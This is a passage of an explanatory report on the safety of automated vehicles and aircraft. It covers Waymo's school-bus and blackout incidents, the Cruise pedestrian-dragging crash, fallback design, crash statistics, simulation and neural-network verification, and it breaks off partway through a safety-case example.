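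Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That total is little evidence of safety without a reliable count of crashes. Ford had reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems by the end of 2025, three of them fatal, but it probably did not hear of every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators.

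### A wrong answer in Austin

Driverless cars have nobody on board to take over, so companies use remote assistance, in which people elsewhere answer queries from the car or suggest a route without driving it. The car can usually stop while it waits, so the person doesn't have to react within seconds. Remote agents also help after accidents. After the Santa Monica collision, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

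But more time doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car stopped first, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

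The car's first decision was correct, but the agent's answer led it to a wrong one. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent said no or what they could see. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, because it combined two questions. A "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have made it easier for the software to detect a conflict between the agent's answer and the camera data.

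The software could also treat the answer as evidence, in the same way as a sensor reading. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

If passing the bus wrongly is 999 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the probability that passing is wrong is below 0.1%. A second "no" from another agent would reduce that probability only to about 0.4%, even if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same unclear image. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a single "no" should rarely be enough. The car could have waited until the bus folded in its stop arms.

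### The school bus recall

The January incident was one of many. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, after Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo said that software updates it completed by 17 November had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But Austin's school district recorded at least four more violations after the update, bringing the total to about two dozen (CBS News, January 2026, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo had refused.

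Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record is much worse, perhaps by a factor of ten. Human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and neither Waymo nor Koopman gives that figure. Whichever record is better, Koopman thinks a company that knows its cars are repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children should have clear criteria for when to stop operating. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day while it worked on a fix.

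On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta have depended on witnesses.

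It is not clear how many of the other incidents involved a remote agent. If many did, improving the car's recognition of school buses would not be enough, because a wrong answer from an agent could still override it. The NTSB investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, so its final report may come in early 2027.

### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they can ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars did this at once that Waymo could not keep up with the requests, according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*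 (2025) reports that some blocked emergency vehicles and that the mayor called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars moved. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

A simple queue shows how quickly this can happen. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose each car normally asks one question an hour, or about 17 a minute for the fleet. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 12 agents can answer 24 questions a minute, so they have time to spare.

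Now suppose that in a blackout every car reaches a dark junction after 10 minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. At first, 100 questions arrive each minute and 76 of them go unanswered. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to ask anything. The agents release 24 cars a minute and each drives for 10 minutes, so

cars moving = 24 × 10 = 240

cars standing = 1,000 − 240 = 760

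average wait = 760 / 24 ≈ 32 minutes

Doubling the number of agents would still leave 520 cars stopped. To keep up, the company would need 50 agents, about four times as many as on an ordinary day. Staffing based on average demand does not allow for a common cause such as the blackout, which makes every car request help at the same time.

In San Francisco, the cars blocked junctions because there were too few agents to handle their questions, and they would have done so even if every answer had been correct. In Austin, an agent was available and answered while the car waited, but gave it false information. Hiring more agents would help in a blackout but would not correct a wrong answer. Asking two agents every question might catch more wrong answers, but it would cut the capacity in this example from 24 questions a minute to 12, and the queue would grow even on an ordinary day. A company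 would have the capacity for second opinions only on a few dangerous questions, such as whether to pass a school bus.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, if the cars sent a request at only one dark junction in five, they would send 20 a minute, which the original 12 agents could handle. The cars would cross the other four junctions without a human check, so the remedy is safe only if their software handles those crossings well enough on its own.

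The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost contact with Waymo's staff. Answering faster would not help with requests that never reached the agents. Waymo later mentioned only the number of requests in its explanation, but both problems could have occurred.

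## Stopping safely after something has gone wrong

When no person can help in time, a driverless car has to deal with a fault by itself. It tries to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk need not be the lowest available, despite the name, so a car stopped just past a blind bend could qualify.

In May 2026, a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of the draft UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises guidance that the car may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. In each case, it should be fully stopped with the parking brake on.

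### From tighter limits to hard braking

Engineers arrange the possible responses to a fault as a ladder. Each step down needs fewer working parts but usually leaves the car in a worse place. The times and distances below are for the example car at 20 m/s and leave out latency. The figures for pulling over are only illustrative, because they depend on the road:

| Action | What must still work | Time and distance |
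|---|---|---|
| Continue with tighter limits | The main computer, power, brakes and steering, and enough sensors for the roads and speeds still allowed | No stop |
| Slow down to 10 m/s | The same, but the sensors can have a shorter range | 5 s, 75 m |
| Pull over | Sensors facing forwards, sideways and backwards, a way to find the road edge, steering, brakes and usually the motor | 15 s, 150 m |
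| Stop in lane | Forward sensors or a recently checked path, steering, brakes, and a computer and power supply to run them | 5 s, 50 m |
| Brake hard | Brakes, their controller, wheel-speed sensors and power | 2.9 s, 28.6 m |

The robotaxi company Cruise used a five-level version, which it described in an engineering report (Cruise, 2024). After a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. After a tolerable fault in a safety system, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. A more serious fault made it pull over. If it lost part of its main driving function, a secondary function slowed it gradually and steered it clear of places such as junctions. If it lost the main function completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

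A car may have to switch to a more limited fallback during a manoeuvre. If its side sensors fail while it is pulling over, it should stop in its lane instead of steering into a gap it can no longer check. Deciding when to start a fallback manoeuvre and which one to choose is the hard part. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO, 2024), an international standard, classifies these manoeuvres. It leaves out how to detect a failure and when to begin a manoeuvre because the industry has no agreed way to classify the many possible causes.

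### Backup brakes, steering and power

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still stop by pressing the brake pedal harder, and can still steer with more effort. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so a single blown fuse could leave it unable to stop. It needs a second way to brake and steer, a second computer to control them and a separate power supply. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault.

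Steering matters even during a short stop. Suppose the car is on a bend with a radius of 500 metres and its wheels are stuck pointing straight ahead. If it brakes hard, it drifts 0.8 metres sideways before it stops, which just keeps it inside a typical lane. If it brakes more gently, at 4 m/s², it drifts 2.5 metres and ends up partly in the next lane.

The backup battery needs to store little energy. A computer, steering motor and brakes that together draw 1 kilowatt for 30 seconds use about 8 watt-hours, roughly half of what a phone battery holds. But the backup battery has to deliver more than 80 amps at 12 volts, which a phone battery cannot do.

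More seriously, a backup can fail unnoticed because the car hardly ever uses it. Suppose the backup brakes fail on average once every 10,000 hours of driving. If the car tests them at the start of each ten-hour day, the chance that they are broken when needed is about 1 in 2,000. If nobody tests them for a year, that chance averages about 16% over the year.

The backup computer also needs a path to follow. It can use the last path that the main computer checked, but a pedestrian may step into that path during a five-second stop. A separate camera or radar reduces this risk, unless the fault that disabled the main computer also disabled the extra sensor.

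### Landing an aircraft without its pilot

An aircraft's fallback has to keep working until the aircraft is on the ground. Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over when the pilot cannot fly, and more than 2,000 aeroplanes now have it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically, for example when the pilot stops responding to prompts or the cabin loses pressure.

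Autoland chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km), taking account of weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. It transmits an emergency code and announces its plans by radio, then flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Autoland is a backup for the pilot, so it still needs the aircraft's controls and positioning equipment to work until touchdown.

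Garmin Autoland first handled a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet (7 km) over Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they let the system continue because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

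The aircraft landed successfully, but its automatic radio message wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". The message also gave the time until landing as 19 minutes, more than 200 times as long as the example car needs to stop in its lane.

Autoland also depends on air traffic controllers. When it chooses an airport, it does not account for closed runways, or for construction or equipment on the runway, according to the US aviation regulator's notice *Emergency Autoland System* (FAA, 2020). Controllers therefore have to clear the runway and the surrounding traffic, and they may get no reply when they call the aircraft. IFATCA notes that there is still no standard international message to tell controllers that an aircraft is flying itself in an emergency.

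In September 2024, an object hit a Cirrus jet near Austin and its Autoland system activated twice, for 10 seconds each time, but the pilot landed the aircraft safely. To guard against false alarms, Autoland waits before it takes control, up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes after it starts automatically. A pilot can also switch it off at any time, but a driverless car has nobody on board to cancel a mistaken fallback.

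### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The timeline below comes from Exponent's report, with some speeds that Koopman read from its graphs. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi touched her:

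| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
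| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her and records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its wheel-speed check triggers another stop | Not published |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

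### Why the robotaxi moved again

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the backups described above would have made no difference. The software carried out the response its designers had specified for a different kind of collision.

After detecting an impact, the software used its most recent object tracks to determine which part of the car had been hit. The car's body hid the woman from its lidar, except for a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Its response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

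The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The software began to pull the car over 0.05 seconds after the car had stopped.

The software pulled the car over because it had misjudged the woman's position, the same error that had led it to record a side impact. Misidentifying her was not the cause, because the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible person. Pulling over is meant to protect the car and other road users from a second collision, but it is safe only if the car's path is clear and nobody is underneath.

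Other evidence was available. Running over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes 1.6 seconds before the car moved off again. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A check on the car's wheels finally stopped it. As the trapped woman resisted the movement, a wheel slipped, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped, without recognising that a person was trapped. According to Koopman, the car could otherwise have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The check worked because it did not depend on the object tracks, but it was not designed for this emergency. The car took another 3 seconds to stop, although hard braking from 7.7 mph takes about half a second.

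### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that it could have stopped in time only if it had begun to brake by the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that avoiding her was physically possible, which is true, but the software would have had no time to recognise her. If recognition had taken 0.2 seconds and the car had then braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 11 mph instead of 18.6 mph, with a third of the energy.

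The stronger criticism is that, in the seconds before she landed, the software did not consider what would happen to her after a collision, even though it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with one. The published figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, though Exponent wrote that it might not have. At that moment, it was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her, and it needed only 8.4 metres to stop with the latency and hard braking assumed earlier.

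Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her. It seems to have added a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds to a braking time of just over a second, and compared the total with the 2.9 seconds available. But a braking car would have taken longer to reach her than one that kept its speed. A driver who began braking 2 seconds after the Nissan hit her would have stopped in about 20 metres, just short of her, though a driver who reacted more slowly would not. Parts of the report are blacked out, so Exponent may have had other reasons for its conclusions.

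Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while she was still crossing its lane. Its software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He considers this inconsistent with a California rule on taking care near pedestrians in crossings. A lower speed would have left more time and distance to respond to an unexpected event, whoever caused it.

There is less dispute about the dragging. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

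### Cruise's reply and recall

Cruise accepted the findings. In a blog post, it called the first impact unavoidable and said that Exponent's account of the causes matched its own. It had already recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023, and said that the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car had "braked aggressively" before contact. According to Exponent's figures, braking had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The recall update changed only how the software detected and responded to collisions. The report mentions no change to how the software tracked a person whom another car had just hit.

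Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, without telling them what it contained. Cruise later stopped operating, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

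### What designers can change

The clearest lesson is that software should keep accounting for a person after it loses track of them. Someone thrown at the Nissan's speed could travel almost 10 metres in a second, far enough to reach the next lane. The software could have estimated the area where she might be, widened it as time passed, and slowed the car as that area spread into its path. When the tracking became intermittent, the robotaxi still had about 16 metres to stop.

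After a possible collision with a person, the car should also stay still until there is good evidence that nobody is underneath. Koopman recommends at least a brief wait for remote assistance. In the Cruise crash, remote staff were connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. One of them later recalled that they could "see and hear the bumps". Waiting only helps if the remote staff act. Koopman found no sign that Cruise's staff called the emergency services, and a bystander did so instead.

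The software should also choose a response that is safe under every plausible explanation of the impact. On a slow city street, stopping was acceptable whether the woman was in front of the car or beside it, but pulling over was acceptable only if she was beside it. Before the car moves again, the software should check evidence independent of the original object tracks, such as wheel resistance or a camera image of the car's underside, so that a single mistake in a map is not enough to set the car moving.

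Developers and regulators also need to count dangerous stops as failures. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the draft UN rules' item on failed fallbacks does not require a report if the car stops in an unsafe place or has conflicts with other road users while stopping. The Cruise car did eventually stop, so the dragging might not have counted under that item, although other reporting rules could cover the injury.

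Stopping too readily also causes harm. Cruise had been criticized for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the decision to make cars pull over so quickly. In August 2024, the company recalled the software on 1,194 vehicles, this time because of unexpected braking, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes the danger that a car following closely might hit one of these vehicles from behind.

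A car that waits after every contact blocks traffic far less than one that stops whenever it is uncertain, because contact is rare. If 1,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day and touched something once every 20,000 miles, waiting five minutes after each contact would block lanes for a total of 25 minutes a day. One needless five-minute stop per car per day would add more than 83 hours.

These figures don't account for where the car stops. A driver approaching at 30 m/s on a motorway needs about 207 metres to stop, under the cautious assumptions US road designers make about human drivers. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 150 metres away, staying there could cause a second crash. After a collision with another vehicle, pulling over may then be better, provided the car can establish that nobody is in its path or underneath it.

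## Showing that the risk is low enough

Any of these safeguards can fail, so a developer has to show that serious failures will be rare enough before it puts a driverless car on public roads. The most direct evidence is a long record of driving without harm, but deaths are so rare that this evidence builds up slowly.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

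e^(−λn)

If the rate of fatal crashes, λ, is 3/n per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−3), or about 5%. After n miles without a fatal crash, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per mile.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this method to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the US rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. To show that they match this lower rate, autonomous cars would have to drive 294 million miles without a death.

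Even a very safe car could fail this test by bad luck. If its true death rate were a tenth of that of human drivers, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 44 years.

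### Why a software update weakens the record

The formula assumes that the rate stays the same for all n miles, but developers keep changing the software. If the current version has driven 20 million miles without a fatal crash, those miles show only that its rate is below 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Miles driven by earlier versions are relevant only if the new version behaves like them, and mileage alone cannot show whether it does.

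Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a fatal crash every 20 million miles, about five times the rate for human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week. After four weeks, there is a 45% chance that the fault has not yet caused a fatal crash, in which case the fleet's overall record would look as good as before.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It says that splitting them would leave too few miles per version for useful statistics, and that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. Both points are fair. Waymo also says it approves new software through a separate safety assessment rather than by past crash rates. A good record over many updates is evidence that this assessment works, but the next update could still contain a serious mistake.

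### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so crash statistics provide stronger evidence about them. Waymo compares the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties. It leaves freeways out of the human drivers' figures and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

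The numbers of crashes below follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals assume that crashes happen independently and treat the human rate as exact:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
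| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the IIHS, a research group funded by insurers. They read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60–75%).

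Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. The usual danger of needless braking is being hit from behind. This happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no reduction.

Insurance claims give a similar result and do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in this research, which makes the research less independent than the IIHS study.

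### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that Waymo's cars drive on different roads from the average driver. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study could not correct for this, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with human drivers in the same places, which accounts for many differences in conditions. It acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day and that its cars have hardly driven in snow.

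The adjustment for location has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards busier streets. Busy streets have more crashes per mile, so an adjustment is reasonable, but one this large needs outside scrutiny, and Waymo publishes the data for checking it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 47% below the IIHS benchmark, and that comparison is unfavourable to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that human drivers might not report.

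Driverless car companies must report crashes that many human drivers would settle privately, which affects comparisons between their crash rates. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo does not correct its figures for crashes that deploy an airbag, and they show a similar reduction.

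Companies also write their own crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the text of these reports and compared the results with the separate data fields that companies fill in. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage suggested that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's classification agreed in only seven. The model may have misclassified some reports, but Jang also found that many left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. Any study based on these accounts may therefore be biased in the companies' favor.

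Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang compared the more serious crashes of several companies' driverless cars with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. When the driverless cars had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo can again best answer this objection with its airbag figures, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

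Comparing Waymo with the average driver also sets a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. An alternative is to compare it with professional drivers. A report by the campaign group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program found 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, according to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece that favours robotaxis. The report put Waymo's rate of deaths and serious injuries higher, but the confidence interval for the New York drivers (0.005–0.015) lies entirely within Waymo's (0.003–0.040), so the data are too uncertain to tell which is safer on that measure.

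The data on deaths alone are weaker still. City Journal counts two fatal crashes in 220 million Waymo miles, and neither killed anyone inside the Waymo car. In one of them, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. The IIHS figures suggest that human drivers would have about five fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing two or fewer. Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to find out, and Waymo agrees that it does not yet have enough data.

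Studies with different weaknesses all show that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than average drivers do in the same cities, so the evidence for this is strong. But the result applies only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that no other company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. A good average can also hide a specific fault, such as the cars' repeated failure to stop for school buses.

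### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, and repeat a test after every update. They can also make rare events common and then correct for having done so. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close in 1 encounter out of 100,000, and the car crashes in 2% of those cases. Ordinary simulation would produce one crash in about 5 million encounters. If engineers include the dangerous manoeuvre in half of 1,000 simulated encounters, they can expect 10 crashes. Each then counts for much less, because the event is 50,000 times as common as on the road:

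crash rate = (10 / 1,000) × (0.00001 / 0.5) = 1 in 5 million encounters

With this method, called importance sampling, engineers need only 1,000 simulations for an estimate that would otherwise require many millions. But the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of 1 in 100,000. If drivers cut in like this ten times as often, the crash rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out dangerous events that the engineers did not include in the simulation, however common they are.

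Other programs search for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. It earns points for causing a collision and loses points for using unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. Engineers can then fix these failures. However, the search does not measure how often failures will happen, and a search that finds none may have missed some.

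Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source Autoware system in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed the tests for only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations.

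Waymo has also used simulation to replay fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes. But people caused all the crashes in the test, so the results can't show what new kinds of crash the software might cause. For example, Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath, which a human driver would be unlikely to do.

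How much engineers can learn from a simulation depends on how realistic it is. A simulation that gives the planning software a perfect list of objects cannot show that the detector misses vans in fog. One that generates camera images can, but only if the simulated fog affects the detector as real fog does. Engineers can check this by recreating real drives in the simulation and comparing the results, but they have few recordings of rare events. Running more simulations does not correct a wrong model, as Schiaparelli's engineers found.

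### Proving what a neural network will do

Simulations test individual cases, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case within stated limits. One of its best-known uses on neural networks was for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. The system's table of scores for possible instructions took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs and scores five possible instructions. The inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

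The networks only approximate the table, so they could give a bad instruction for inputs between the ones engineers had tested. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published *Reluplex*, a program that can rule this out for a whole range of inputs. Each network has 300 units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. For any given set of units passing on their inputs, the rest of the calculation is simple algebra. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so no computer can check them one by one.

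A tiny network shows how programs avoid most of this work. Suppose its input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, so a quick calculation gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. If the program considers positive and negative values of x separately, only one unit can be active in each case, so the limit falls to 1 and the proof is complete. On a large network, a program tries to handle most units with quick limits like these and splits the problem only where it has to.

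*Reluplex* proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, with "near" and "from the left" defined as exact ranges of distance and angle. It also proved that 42 of the networks always give an instruction when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Some proofs took many hours, and some attempts ran out of time. One attempt found an input for which a network broke the intended rule, which gives engineers the exact case they need to fix.

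Newer programs can prove many of the same properties in seconds or minutes. By 2022, the annual competition for these programs included an image recognition network with about 138 million weights, although the task was only to prove that very small changes to a few pixels would not change the answer. The driving model that Nvidia shrinks to fit in a car still has about 2 billion weights. Proofs usually get harder as the network grows and the range of inputs widens.

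It is also harder to state what to prove about a driving network. Engineers can express "another aircraft is approaching from the left" as a range of angles, but nobody can write a formula for every camera image that contains a pedestrian. Engineers can prove that a network still recognises a pedestrian if every pixel in one photograph changes by up to 1%, but that proof does not cover fog or a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

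Proving that a network gives the right output for each input does not show that the inputs are true. If another aircraft is on the right but a faulty sensor places it on the left, a verified collision-avoidance network will command a strong right turn, towards the other aircraft. The original MCAS followed its rules when it responded to a false reading, so proving that it followed them would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

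A single correct instruction does not guarantee a safe flight. To prove that two aircraft will never collide, researchers have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move and how quickly they respond, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a general claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for engineers to support with tests, calculations or proofs. Dividing the claim can make a rare event easier to assess.

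Suppose a developer claims that its cars will hit a stationary vehicle less than once in 100 million miles. Showing this by driving alone would take 300 million miles without such a crash. If the cars meet a stationary vehicle in their lane once every 1,000 miles, they can fail in no more than 1 encounter in 100,000. The developer might support this with two smaller claims:

- The main software misses no more than 1 stationary vehicle in 10,000.
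- A separate emergency braking system fails in no more than 1 in 20 of the cases that the main software misses.

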